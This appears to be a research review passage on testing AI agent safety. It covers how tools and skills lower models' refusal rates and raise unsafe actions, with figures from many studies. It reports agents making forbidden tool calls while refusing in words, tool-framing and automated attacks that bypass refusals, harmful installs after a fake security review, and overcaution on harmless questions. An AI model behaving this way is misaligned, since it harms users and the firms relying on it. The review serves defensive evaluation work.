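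Errors in scoring matter more when failures are rare. Many evaluators use a language model to judge, from the record of a run, whether the agent broke a rule. Suppose the judge misses 10% of the runs in which the agent broke a rule and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the agent broke a rule in 5 runs out of 100, the judge will flag about 14 runs, nearly 10 of them wrongly. For the four rates in the table above, the measured rates would be 11.6%, 13.2%, 12.4% and 22%, and the interaction would shrink from 10 percentage points to 8.

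In BARC-Bench, the judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90.0% of 300 runs, and the reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time. The reviewers saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. Overall agreement also doesn't separate failures the judge missed from failures it reported wrongly, and a tester needs the rate of each to correct the measured failure rates.

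A judge's errors are worst when they depend on the configuration. If the judge becomes stricter after reading that the agent had a risky-looking skill, the results can show an interaction that doesn't exist. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) guards against this by hiding the retrieved skills and the experimental condition from the judge. It uses fixed programmatic checks for anything the record can settle, such as whether a file is gone, and uses the judge only for cases that need interpretation. Runs that the judge can't resolve don't count towards the unsafe action rate. This is reasonable if such runs are equally common in every condition, and the paper tracks the share of scored runs for each condition.

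### Available components and loaded ones

The numbers so far assume that a component marked "on" is in the context, but the tester can only make the tidying skill available. If the model loads the skill in a third of the runs where it could, the failure can happen in only about 20 of the 60 runs with the shell and the skill on. The chance of seeing it falls from 95% to 64%. Reaching 95% with random draws takes 718 runs instead of 239.

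A log of what loaded in each run lets the tester report how many runs actually included each combination. To measure the skill's effect, the tester should still compare runs in which it was available with runs in which it was not, because availability was assigned at random, regardless of the task. If availability adds 4 percentage points to the failure rate and the model loads the skill in a third of the runs where it is available, loading it adds about 12 points in the runs where it loads. This calculation assumes that a skill has no effect until it loads, which may be wrong because an extra entry in the skill list can change which other skills the model picks.

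An instruction in the context can also have almost no effect. Wiedmann and colleagues varied how strongly the prompt told the agent to verify its answer. The share of runs in which it checked the answer against reference data rose only from 19% with no such instruction to 22% with the strictest one. Adding a tool for checking answers roughly tripled the share. A safety test of the instruction alone would mostly have measured runs in which the agent didn't follow it.

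### From a small test to a large deployment

Deployed agents perform far more runs than any test includes. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means about one failure a day. Ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such failures from much smaller tests.

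Jones and colleagues estimated each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the bad behaviour on any one attempt, instead of recording whether it produced a bad answer. This estimate is informative even if no bad answer has appeared yet. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. If p is the elicitation probability, the highest values of −log(−log p) often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it.

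For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 at least 0.1%. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3, so the second is three quarters of the first. The method assumes that this ratio stays the same for each further factor of ten. The next two logarithms are then −2.25 and −1.69, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

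Most of the tests used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, it was 86%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. In an experiment closer to the problem of configurations, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, and forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or similar answer under the worst of them. The average error was 5 percentage points, but the questions were multiple-choice and the model took no actions.

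The method assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ. Hilton (2025) warns in *Low probability estimation* that rare failures can become much more likely when the input distribution shifts.

Later work found problems even without a shift. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, they randomly split a set of prompts into 250 for testing and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was still about 60 times too low. They point out that a small random sample can miss a rare kind of input, in which case the line describes only the common kinds. For an agent, the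 rare kind might be a particular set of four or five components together with an unusual memory. Their solution is to train the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast, which they have tried on language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Researchers have also reduced the number of samples needed to measure the probabilities themselves. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them on a single attempt, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples when they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration mathematically. This method requires access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered single replies,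 not long runs with tools.

OpenAI instead avoids extrapolation by using a very large sample of realistic inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They later compared the predictions with what the released model did. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real set-up, not from changes in what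 users asked.

For programming agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tool results, because an untested agent with real tools could do real damage. When the simulating model could consult the original run, the code and past tool results, a second model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. According to OpenAI, the method is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. Past conversations can't show how people will use a tool that didn't exist when they took place, so a firm that adds a payments tool to its agent has to test the new configurations directly.

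## Experiments on tools: does refusal in chat carry over?

The most direct way to test whether a component matters is to change only that component and keep the request the same. Several groups have done this with tools by asking a model for something harmful in chat, asking again with tools available, and comparing the results. Almost every model refuses less often with tools, but the drop ranges from about 2 to 84 percentage points, depending on the model and on what counts as a failure.

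Early comparisons changed more than the tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, cite a test in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model refused in chat, but the testers had also rewritten the requests. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reported lower refusal rates and safety scores for models that could look things up. In *SciHazard* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 refused 53.7% of hazardous science requests on its own and 12.1% inside a web-research harness. The harness, its instructions and the retrieved text changed along with the tools, so these figures don't isolate the tools' effect.

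### The same request with and without tools

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Half are harmful, made up of 384 requests in three versions each: plain chat, chat with five tools for the field (such as one that sends a wire transfer), and the same tools with jailbreak-style pressure added. Twenty fixed rules determine whether a tool call is unsafe, for example because it requests protected health data or fills in an approval field with "skip_approval".

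The table shows the results for five open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Same, under pressure | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
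| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat and then made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289. Pressure raised this to about 190. A chat refusal is still somewhat predictive, since every model made unsafe calls less often on the requests it had refused. A refusal halved the rate for Llama but lowered it only from 62% to 52% for Qwen. A system prompt with explicit safety rules made all five models less likely to make an unsafe call after refusing in chat, but Qwen still did so 39% of the time.

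Command-R's low figures are weak evidence that it is safe. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The three versions also differ in wording. The chat prompts don't mention tools, while the others name specific ones, so part of the effect may come from the phrasing. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* suggests that phrasing matters a lot. It compares 1,040 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt states a harmful aim directly and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations. The tool framing lowered refusal from 85% to 45% in GPT-OSS-20b, from 77% to 46% in DeepSeek-Chat and from 81% to 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fraud and discrimination were easy to disguise as routine operations, but hate speech was not, probably because the harm is in the words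 themselves.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B identically worded prompts under three conditions: no tools, tools with violations allowed, and tools with violations blocked. Their simulated bank allows at most $1,000 per transfer and forbids splitting a larger sum. Each model received 50 prompts in each of five categories under each condition, for 1,500 runs in total. With tools, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 63% of the ordinary requests and 85% of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral did so in 0% and 76%, respectively.

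*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that adding tools increases policy violations under identical prompts. The results support this for most categories, but the study has weaknesses. Its abstract reports perfect compliance in chat, yet Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of chat replies, the same as its violation rate with tools in the emergency category. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to blocking, but nothing was blocked in the condition that produced the 41%.

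### When a tool is merely visible

Unlike a chat model, a model with tools can see the tools and is usually expected to use them. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested these two differences separately in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They used AgentHarm, a public set of harmful agent tasks, and added instructions and tools step by step without changing the task text. Instructions to behave like an agent, without any tools, changed refusal rates by between −2 and +8 points. They next showed the model the relevant tools but asked it to answer in ordinary English, and finally told it to make the tool call.

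| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to make the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

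Visible tools alone produced between 23% and 62% of the full drop. In another version, the system prompt still told the model to make tool calls, contradicting the request for English, and the share rose to between 35% and 88%. Some of the drop may come from a change in scoring, because a judge model read the chat replies, while a program looked for the harmful call once tools were present.

Paturi and colleagues have cleaner evidence that the mere presence of a tool matters, though in harmless tasks and in the opposite direction. They asked six models 500 easy questions, identically worded, with and without a related tool that couldn't answer them. For example, they might ask a model which planet is closest to the Sun while giving it a tool for looking up astronomical data. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

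Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4% when it had a tool, even though it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. Without a tool it correctly named an anemometer, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B (95.8% to 94.6%) and Grok 4.1 Fast (99.6% to 100%) showed no such effect. A short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer raised the other four models' scores by 28 to 46 points.

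So a tool can make a model less willing to help with harmless requests as well as more willing to help with harmful ones. Removing the payments tool from the office agent might therefore change how it handles requests that have nothing to do with payments. Testers also need to include harmless requests, because otherwise an agent that has stopped doing its job will look safe.

### Recognising harm and refusing

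A model with tools might refuse less because it no longer detects the harm in a request, or because it detects the harm and acts anyway. To find out which, Rodríguez and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The difference gives a direction, and a request's position along it serves as a harm score.

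The direction found in chat still separated harmful from harmless requests when the models had tools. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one scored higher 76–91% of the time, depending on the model. But while the models refused even requests with low harm scores in chat, with tools they mostly refused only those above a much higher threshold. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

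This suggests a change in how the model turns recognition into refusal. That inference assumes that a given score means the same thing in both settings, which is uncertain because adding tools shifts the activations in many directions at once. The refusals that remain also seem weaker. The researchers ran an automated attack that searches for text to add to a prompt, using only requests that the model had refused both in chat and with tools. Within 40 search steps, the attack broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and none of its refusals in chat.

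Gupta and colleagues tested whether restoring the refusal signal would undo the damage. They found a direction in much the same way, from harmful and harmless chat prompts, and measured the signal along it just before the model began its reply. With tools available, the signal was weaker in four of the five models and showed no clear change in Llama. In all five, a randomly chosen run with unsafe calls had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe run 76–86% of the time.

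The researchers then took the signal's value from the matching chat prompt and wrote it into the run with tools, leaving all other activations as they were. This reversed 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command-R. If the weakened signal were the whole cause, it should have reversed nearly all of them. It did reverse 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls before the change. In most reversals, the model made no call at all. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe 80–96% of the time.

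The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than it affects which action the model chooses. Refusal may also depend on other directions, or on other places in the network. Removing the supposed refusal signal in chat made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often (Qwen went from 78% to 94%), so it is doubtful that restoring the signal restores refusal in them. Strengthening the signal beyond its chat level isn't a good fix either, because in Mistral and Llama the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of the harmless ones.

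Training gives a more hopeful result, because refusals learned in chat can carry over to tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained seven open-weight models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with normal answers, with no tool calls in the training data. Afterwards, the rate of fetching web pages for harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 55 for Hermes-3 and 62 for Mistral-Nemo, while all three still used the tool on at least 95% of harmless requests. But the other four models lost some or all of their normal tool use, and the researchers trained each model only once.

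### Image tools and long runs

Tools can make models less likely to refuse, even when the tools themselves can't do any harm. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a typical request, the user provides an image of a pickpocket at work and asks how to do the same. The tools could zoom in, label objects, read text or run code on the image. A model failed if it gave a harmful written answer.

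Every model failed more often with tools than without them on all three sets of requests. The failure rate rose by an average of 5.7 points, with increases ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. The paper's headline figure of 68.7% is the relative increase for GLM-5V-Turbo on one set, where its failure rate rose from 24.9% to 42.0%. The prompt format explains little of the increase. In five commercial models, tools added 3.8 points under a minimal prompt and 4.2 under a more structured one.

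Takehi and colleagues propose two explanations. One is context dilution, in which the harmful request becomes a smaller part of the context as tool results pile up, and so has less influence on the answer. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero in runs with no tool calls and rose steadily with each additional call. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model controls how many calls it makes, and a model that is already going to help may make more calls for that reason.

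A better test changes the context directly. The researchers repeated the original request and image after the last tool result, just before the final answer. Failures fell in every model, by 7.6% on average. If that is a relative figure, it is about 3 percentage points, or roughly half of the increase from adding tools. The content of the tool results seems to matter less. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged led to almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%).

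The other explanation, which the researchers call safety focus displacement, is that the model focuses on describing what the tools found. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, 52% of the refusals with tools began by describing the image, compared with about 19% of those without. This shows that the models write refusals differently with tools, but not that the difference causes any failures.

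### Refusing in words while acting

A model can also refuse in words and make a forbidden tool call in the same run. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira gave six commercial and open-weight models tools for work such as querying clinical records, and analysed 13,533 runs with forbidden requests. Their study has no condition without tools, although later papers cite it as a comparison with chat. They scored each run's final reply and tool calls separately. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made one in 7% of the runs where it refused in words.

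The final reply comes after the calls, so some of these refusals may be a response to the data the calls returned. A refusal at that point limits the harm if the tool only reads data, but it would come too late to stop a payment. Nawal and colleagues found a written refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of the harmful calls made by the open-weight models they tested.

Counting only tool calls can also mislead, so a tester has to score the text of the answers as well. Mistral-7B fetched the page for just 7.8% of the harmful requests in that study, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it gave a harmful answer to another 59.5% without fetching the page.

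### Newer models and rankings

Most of the large effects come from open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Failure rates rose by less than 5 points for the newest commercial models in these experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, both from spring 2026. The rise may be small because these models were trained better or because the tools were harmless. Newer models aren't always less affected, since Gemini 3 Flash failed 15 points more often in Google's own version with built-in image tools.

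None of the experiments includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that it handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because that comparison is between two models, it doesn't show whether either one refuses less when given tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

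Even if chat scores overstate how safe models are with tools, they could still help in choosing between models, provided the models rank in the same order in both settings. The published rates allow a rough check. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the order with tools is the same as in chat, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Study | Models | Failure with tools | Rank correlation with chat |
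|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | 11 | Harmful answer in words | 0.95 |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | 8 | Harmful tool call | 0.24 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 5 | Unsafe tool call | −0.10 |

The models' ranking by refusal rate in chat carries over well when tools only help the model answer, but poorly when the tool call itself does the harm. The two low figures are imprecise because they come from only eight and five models. Rodríguez and colleagues' chat scores are also too close together to rank the models well, since seven of the eight refused between 89% and 100% of the requests. With tools, the same seven refused between 10% and 79%, a difference that a buyer looking only at chat scores would have missed.

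Safety scores from tool experiments can also rank models misleadingly, because a run with no tool calls counts as safe. In Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21–33%. But Claude often made no calls, and among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11–24% of the time. When the prompt encouraged tool use, DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because it made fewer calls.

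Different agent tests also rank models differently. Wang and Han (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared the rankings of 18 models on three agent tests. The rankings on two of them, AgentHarm and a test in which models judge records of other agents' runs, had a correlation of 0.02. A firm that replaced its chat score with a single agent score could therefore still pick the wrong model.

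## Experiments on skills: alone and in combination

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* finds that adding useful, harmless skills leads agents to break safety rules more often when the request is harmful. This might seem surprising, because a skill mostly explains how to use tools the agent already has, whereas a tool lets the agent do something new.

### Adding harmless skills

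The researchers gave five models 316 harmful requests from three public test sets, along with a related harmless request for each. SafeAgentBench covers household chores in a simulator (150 pairs), AgentHarm covers online services and similar tools (101), and LPS-Bench covers computer work such as editing files and changing settings (65). The agents attempted the requests without skills and then with the three skills a retriever ranked most relevant. The prompt, tools, permissions and starting state were the same both times.

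A language model wrote the skills from records of successful runs on other, harmless tasks. One skill explains how to download an image, edit it and post it with a caption. In the paper's opening example, an agent without skills refuses to microwave a mobile phone, but when given general instructions for such chores, it puts the phone in and turns the microwave on, even though it has recognised the danger.

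With skills, the agents' completion rate on the harmless tasks rose by 10.3 percentage points. Their unsafe action rate on the harmful requests also rose by 10.3 points, with an increase for every model on every test set. Skills from experts raised the unsafe action rate by 12.7 points, so the increase can't be due only to how the language model wrote its skills.

To find out what caused the rise, the researchers replaced the matched skills with random ones from the same collection or with unrelated descriptive text of equal length. The table shows the five models' average unsafe action rates, calculated from the published results.

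| Added to the context | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.2% | 24.7% | 49.5% | 43.1% |
| Neutral text | 54.8% | 20.5% | 42.1% | 39.1% |
| Random skills | 63.5% | 18.6% | 48.0% | 43.4% |
| Matched skills | 70.9% | 30.9% | 58.5% | 53.4% |

The rise comes from the skill fitting the request. A longer context doesn't explain it, since neutral text lowered the rate. The skill format doesn't explain it either, since random skills left the average almost unchanged. Random skills did, however, raise the rate by 8 points on SafeAgentBench and lower it by 6 on AgentHarm. The increase on SafeAgentBench may occur because household chores share many steps, such as finding an object and picking it up, so even a random skill often fits.

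Further tests on one model, Qwen3-30B, changed the content of the matched skills.

| Context for Qwen3-30B | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Full skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Skills without the steps | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Steps only | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Records of the original runs | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |

Removing the steps brought the rate close to or below its level without skills. The records of the original runs describe the same work as the skills but had less effect. Turning experience into instructions therefore seems to increase the risk, although the versions also differ in length and wording.

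### Noise, ability and willingness

The paper also compares individual runs, and 50 of the 151 that were safe without skills became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent broke a rule but never completed the harmful goal, so a test that counted only completed goals would have missed them. The counts match the published rates of only one of the five models, Qwen3-30B, so they describe that model alone.

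Some of these changes are probably noise, since 11 of the 165 runs that were unsafe without skills became safe with them. If skills had no effect, chance would move about as many runs one way as the other, so perhaps 11 of the 50 changes to unsafe are noise. The remaining difference of 39 is too large to be chance. On AgentHarm alone, however, 14 runs became unsafe and 6 became safe, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it can't show which individual requests the skills affected.

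It is also unclear whether skills make agents more willing to do harm or just better at it. A run counts as safe if the agent refuses or if it tries and fails before reaching a forbidden action. Skills helped with harmless tasks by the same amount, so some of the new violations may reflect greater competence. A firm using one of these agents suffers the same harm either way. But if competence is the main cause, a stronger model that already knows the steps should gain less from the skill.

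Four of the models have 20 to 30 billion parameters, and the fifth, GPT-5.4-nano, is a small commercial model. Even without skills, the five models broke a rule on 43% of the harmful requests. Skills may have a much smaller effect on a large model that refuses nearly all such requests. The study also measured unsafe actions only on harmful requests, whereas most requests to an office agent are harmless, so it doesn't show whether a tidying skill makes an agent delete too much when someone asks it to tidy up.

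### Better skills and a check before each action

The researchers then had GPT-5.4-nano try to improve the skills over 100 rounds, using feedback from harmless tasks. The procedure kept a revision only if it raised the average score on harmless validation tasks by at least 0.01 and didn't reduce the share of tasks completed in full. Success on harmless tasks rose by 9.6 points, but the unsafe action rate rose by another 4.9 points, and every final set of skills was less safe than the set it started from. A firm that tested its skills only on harmless tasks would see the higher success rate and miss the rise in unsafe actions. The same could happen with skills that an agent writes into its own memory.

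Checking each action before it ran reduced the risk considerably. For Qwen3-30B, a language model reviewed every proposed tool call and ended the run if it classified the call as unsafe. Its input included the request and up to 20 earlier steps, but not the skills. With skills loaded, this check lowered the unsafe action rate from 86.7% to 44.0% on SafeAgentBench, from 30.7% to 6.9% on AgentHarm, and from 66.2% to 20.0% on LPS-Bench. All three rates are lower than the same agent's rates with neither skills nor the check.

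The check lowered success on harmless tasks by 3 to 8 points, but the agent still did slightly better than the version without skills. The check was better at preventing completed harm than at preventing single violations. On LPS-Bench, the agent completed only 3.1% of the harmful goals but still carried out a forbidden action in 20% of the runs.

Skills can also make models less likely to agree to a harmful request. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave six models one harmful request, to download a program and run it, and changed only the skills in the system prompt. The models agreed in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills, and 11 of 18 with a pair whose combined abilities matched the attack. The test was small and scored the models' replies, not their tool calls. The request also spelled out what to do, so the skills had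 no missing steps to supply, and their text may just have made the models a little more cautious, as neutral text did in the larger study.

The choice of model had a bigger effect than the choice of skills. Wang and colleagues ran a related test with the same request and three pairs of skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the full command in all nine runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight.

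### Two skills on one path

An agent often uses several skills in one task, and one skill's output can become the next one's input. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a path, meaning a sequence of skills in which each one influences the next, as the unit of risk. The risk of a path is r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the path in a given situation, and q is the probability that following it leads to harm.

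Suppose the office agent's tidying skill collects loose drafts in one folder, and its publishing skill puts a folder on the firm's website. Each does its job properly. In 20% of tidying tasks, the agent then publishes the folder, and in 10% of those cases the folder contains a confidential draft. The risk of publishing a confidential draft by this path is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% per tidying task.

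A tester who runs ordinary tidying tasks needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure. Telling the agent to use both skills in that order makes *a* close to 1, so 29 runs are enough for the same chance. But runs with that instruction measure only *q*, so the tester still needs ordinary runs to estimate *a*.

Xie and colleagues estimate the total risk across N paths as 1 − (1 − r̄)ᴺ, where r̄ is the average risk per path. Ten skills form 90 ordered pairs. If each pair has a risk of 0.1%, the total risk is 8.6%. Thirty skills form 870 pairs, and the total at the same risk per pair is 58%.

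The researchers present this formula as a rough approximation, and it probably overstates the danger of a large collection. It treats the paths as independent and assumes that each path's risk stays the same as the collection grows. But an agent can follow only a few paths in a single task, so adding more skills should make each path less likely. If every task used one path, and each path did harm 0.5% of the time, the total risk would be 0.5% whether the collection had ten skills or thirty.

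### Measuring path risk

Xie and colleagues tested three ways one skill can influence another. In the first, one skill finds a target, such as a file or a device, and another acts on it. They ran 150 such pairs five times each on nine models, in a simulated environment. With a neutral request, the average rate of harm was 33.6% with both skills, 1.4% with the acting skill alone and 0% with the finding skill alone. By the additive measure used earlier, that is an interaction of about 32 percentage points.

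However, the scoring makes the low single-skill rates almost inevitable. A run counts as harmful only if the agent acts on the same target that the first skill found, which is hardly possible when one of the skills is missing. The rate at which agents completed the path when they had all the skills is more informative. It averaged 33.6%, and rose only to 35.9% when the request explicitly named the path, so in these tasks most models that would follow the path on request also found it by themselves.

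In the second experiment, the agent had to decide whether to install a harmful skill, sometimes after another skill had produced a favourable security review. The table shows the five models tested in both experiments.

| Model | Harm with acting skill alone | Harm with both skills | Harmful installation without review | With favourable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
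| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 30.0% | 5.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest of these models in the first experiment and tied for the least safe in the second. A single score for "skill combination" would hide this difference. The second experiment shows that one wrong security review can lead an agent to do something it otherwise reliably refuses to do. It is unclear how much the agent is to blame, since people use such reviews to decide what to install.

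The third experiment is the weakest evidence for a combination effect. Ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance and staffing. They approved 15.7% of requests after unrelated text, 27.0% after an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% after strong but non-binding advice from another skill. The 71.8% relative increase highlighted in the paper's abstract is the rise from 15.7% to 27.0%, and no skill passed anything to another in the 27.0% condition.

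A stricter comparison on 52 of the cases included a skill that reported only plain findings. The approval rate was 14.6% after unrelated text, 18.4% after the plain findings, 35.1% after the ordinary task description and 39.6% after the strong advice. Most of the rise therefore came from the ordinary task description, which any agent might have in its context with or without a second skill.

### How often ordinary skills combine badly

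Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, ran unmodified skills from public marketplaces in pairs. They tested 70 pairs for each of eight kinds of harm, including leaked passwords and destroyed files. Automated security scanners had passed about 98% of the skills individually. When the request encouraged the agent to connect the two skills, the target harm occurred in 27.9% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, an older model.

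Those requests supplied part of the connection, so the skills alone don't fully explain the results. In a second comparison, the researchers used plain, harmless requests and chose the pairs differently.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Pairs that caused the target harm | Share of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that together suit the harm | 95 | 17.0% |
| Topics related to the harm | 40 | 7.1% |
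| At random | 17 | 3.1% |

Choosing skills with complementary abilities raised the rate to 17.0%, more than five times the rate for random pairs. Zhou and colleagues picked the complementary pairs with a particular harm in mind, so the 17.0% doesn't estimate the danger to an ordinary user. The rate for random pairs is a closer estimate, but people don't install skills at random.

Another approach is to count risky pairs without running them. Wang and colleagues scanned the pairs formed by 651 individually acceptable skills from one marketplace and flagged 22% because of the abilities they combined, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. A person checked a sample of the warnings and confirmed only about 18% of them. The researchers project that roughly 4% of all the pairs pose a real risk. In the path model, such a scan identifies which paths exist but measures neither a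 nor q.

### Tests that start with a dangerous skill

In two benchmarks, the user's request is harmless and the skill is dangerous, the reverse of the first experiment. For *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and wrote a harmless task for each. Of these, 139 are plainly malicious. Whether the other 124 are harmful depends on context. For example, a skill may send documents to an outside service that the user may or may not have approved.

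The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and harness, and the share of unsafe runs ranged from 17% to 53%. The request usually told the agent to use the skill, so these figures correspond to q in the path model. For three models, they also ran the same tasks without the skill.

| Model | Malicious skills: without | With | Context-dependent skills: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2.2% | 29.5% | 16.1% | 50.0% |
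| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% | 40.3% | 25.0% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.6% | 25.8% |

The skills made every model less safe, but they didn't cause all of the unsafe behavior. On the context-dependent tasks, Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe in 25% of runs without a skill and 47.6% with one, an increase of 22.6 points. Even without a skill, an agent may, for example, read private files that the task doesn't require. Without this comparison, a tester might have attributed the whole 47.6% to the skill.

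Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, and a language model scored the results. Two other judges agreed with it on whether a run was dangerous in 89% and 79% of the cases they rechecked. The less consistent judge often gave a verdict without opening the evidence files.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, instead started with 47 harmless tasks and created 155 cases by tampering with the skills and nearby files. For each case, they wrote a fixed program that checks for signs of the particular attack, such as leaked data in the final document. This avoids many of the errors of a language-model judge, but the program can miss other harm that the agent does. Their comparison with untampered tasks is also less useful for safety, because it reports one agent's success rate, which fell from 50.0% to 31.7% under attack, but not how often that agent acted unsafely without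 the attack.

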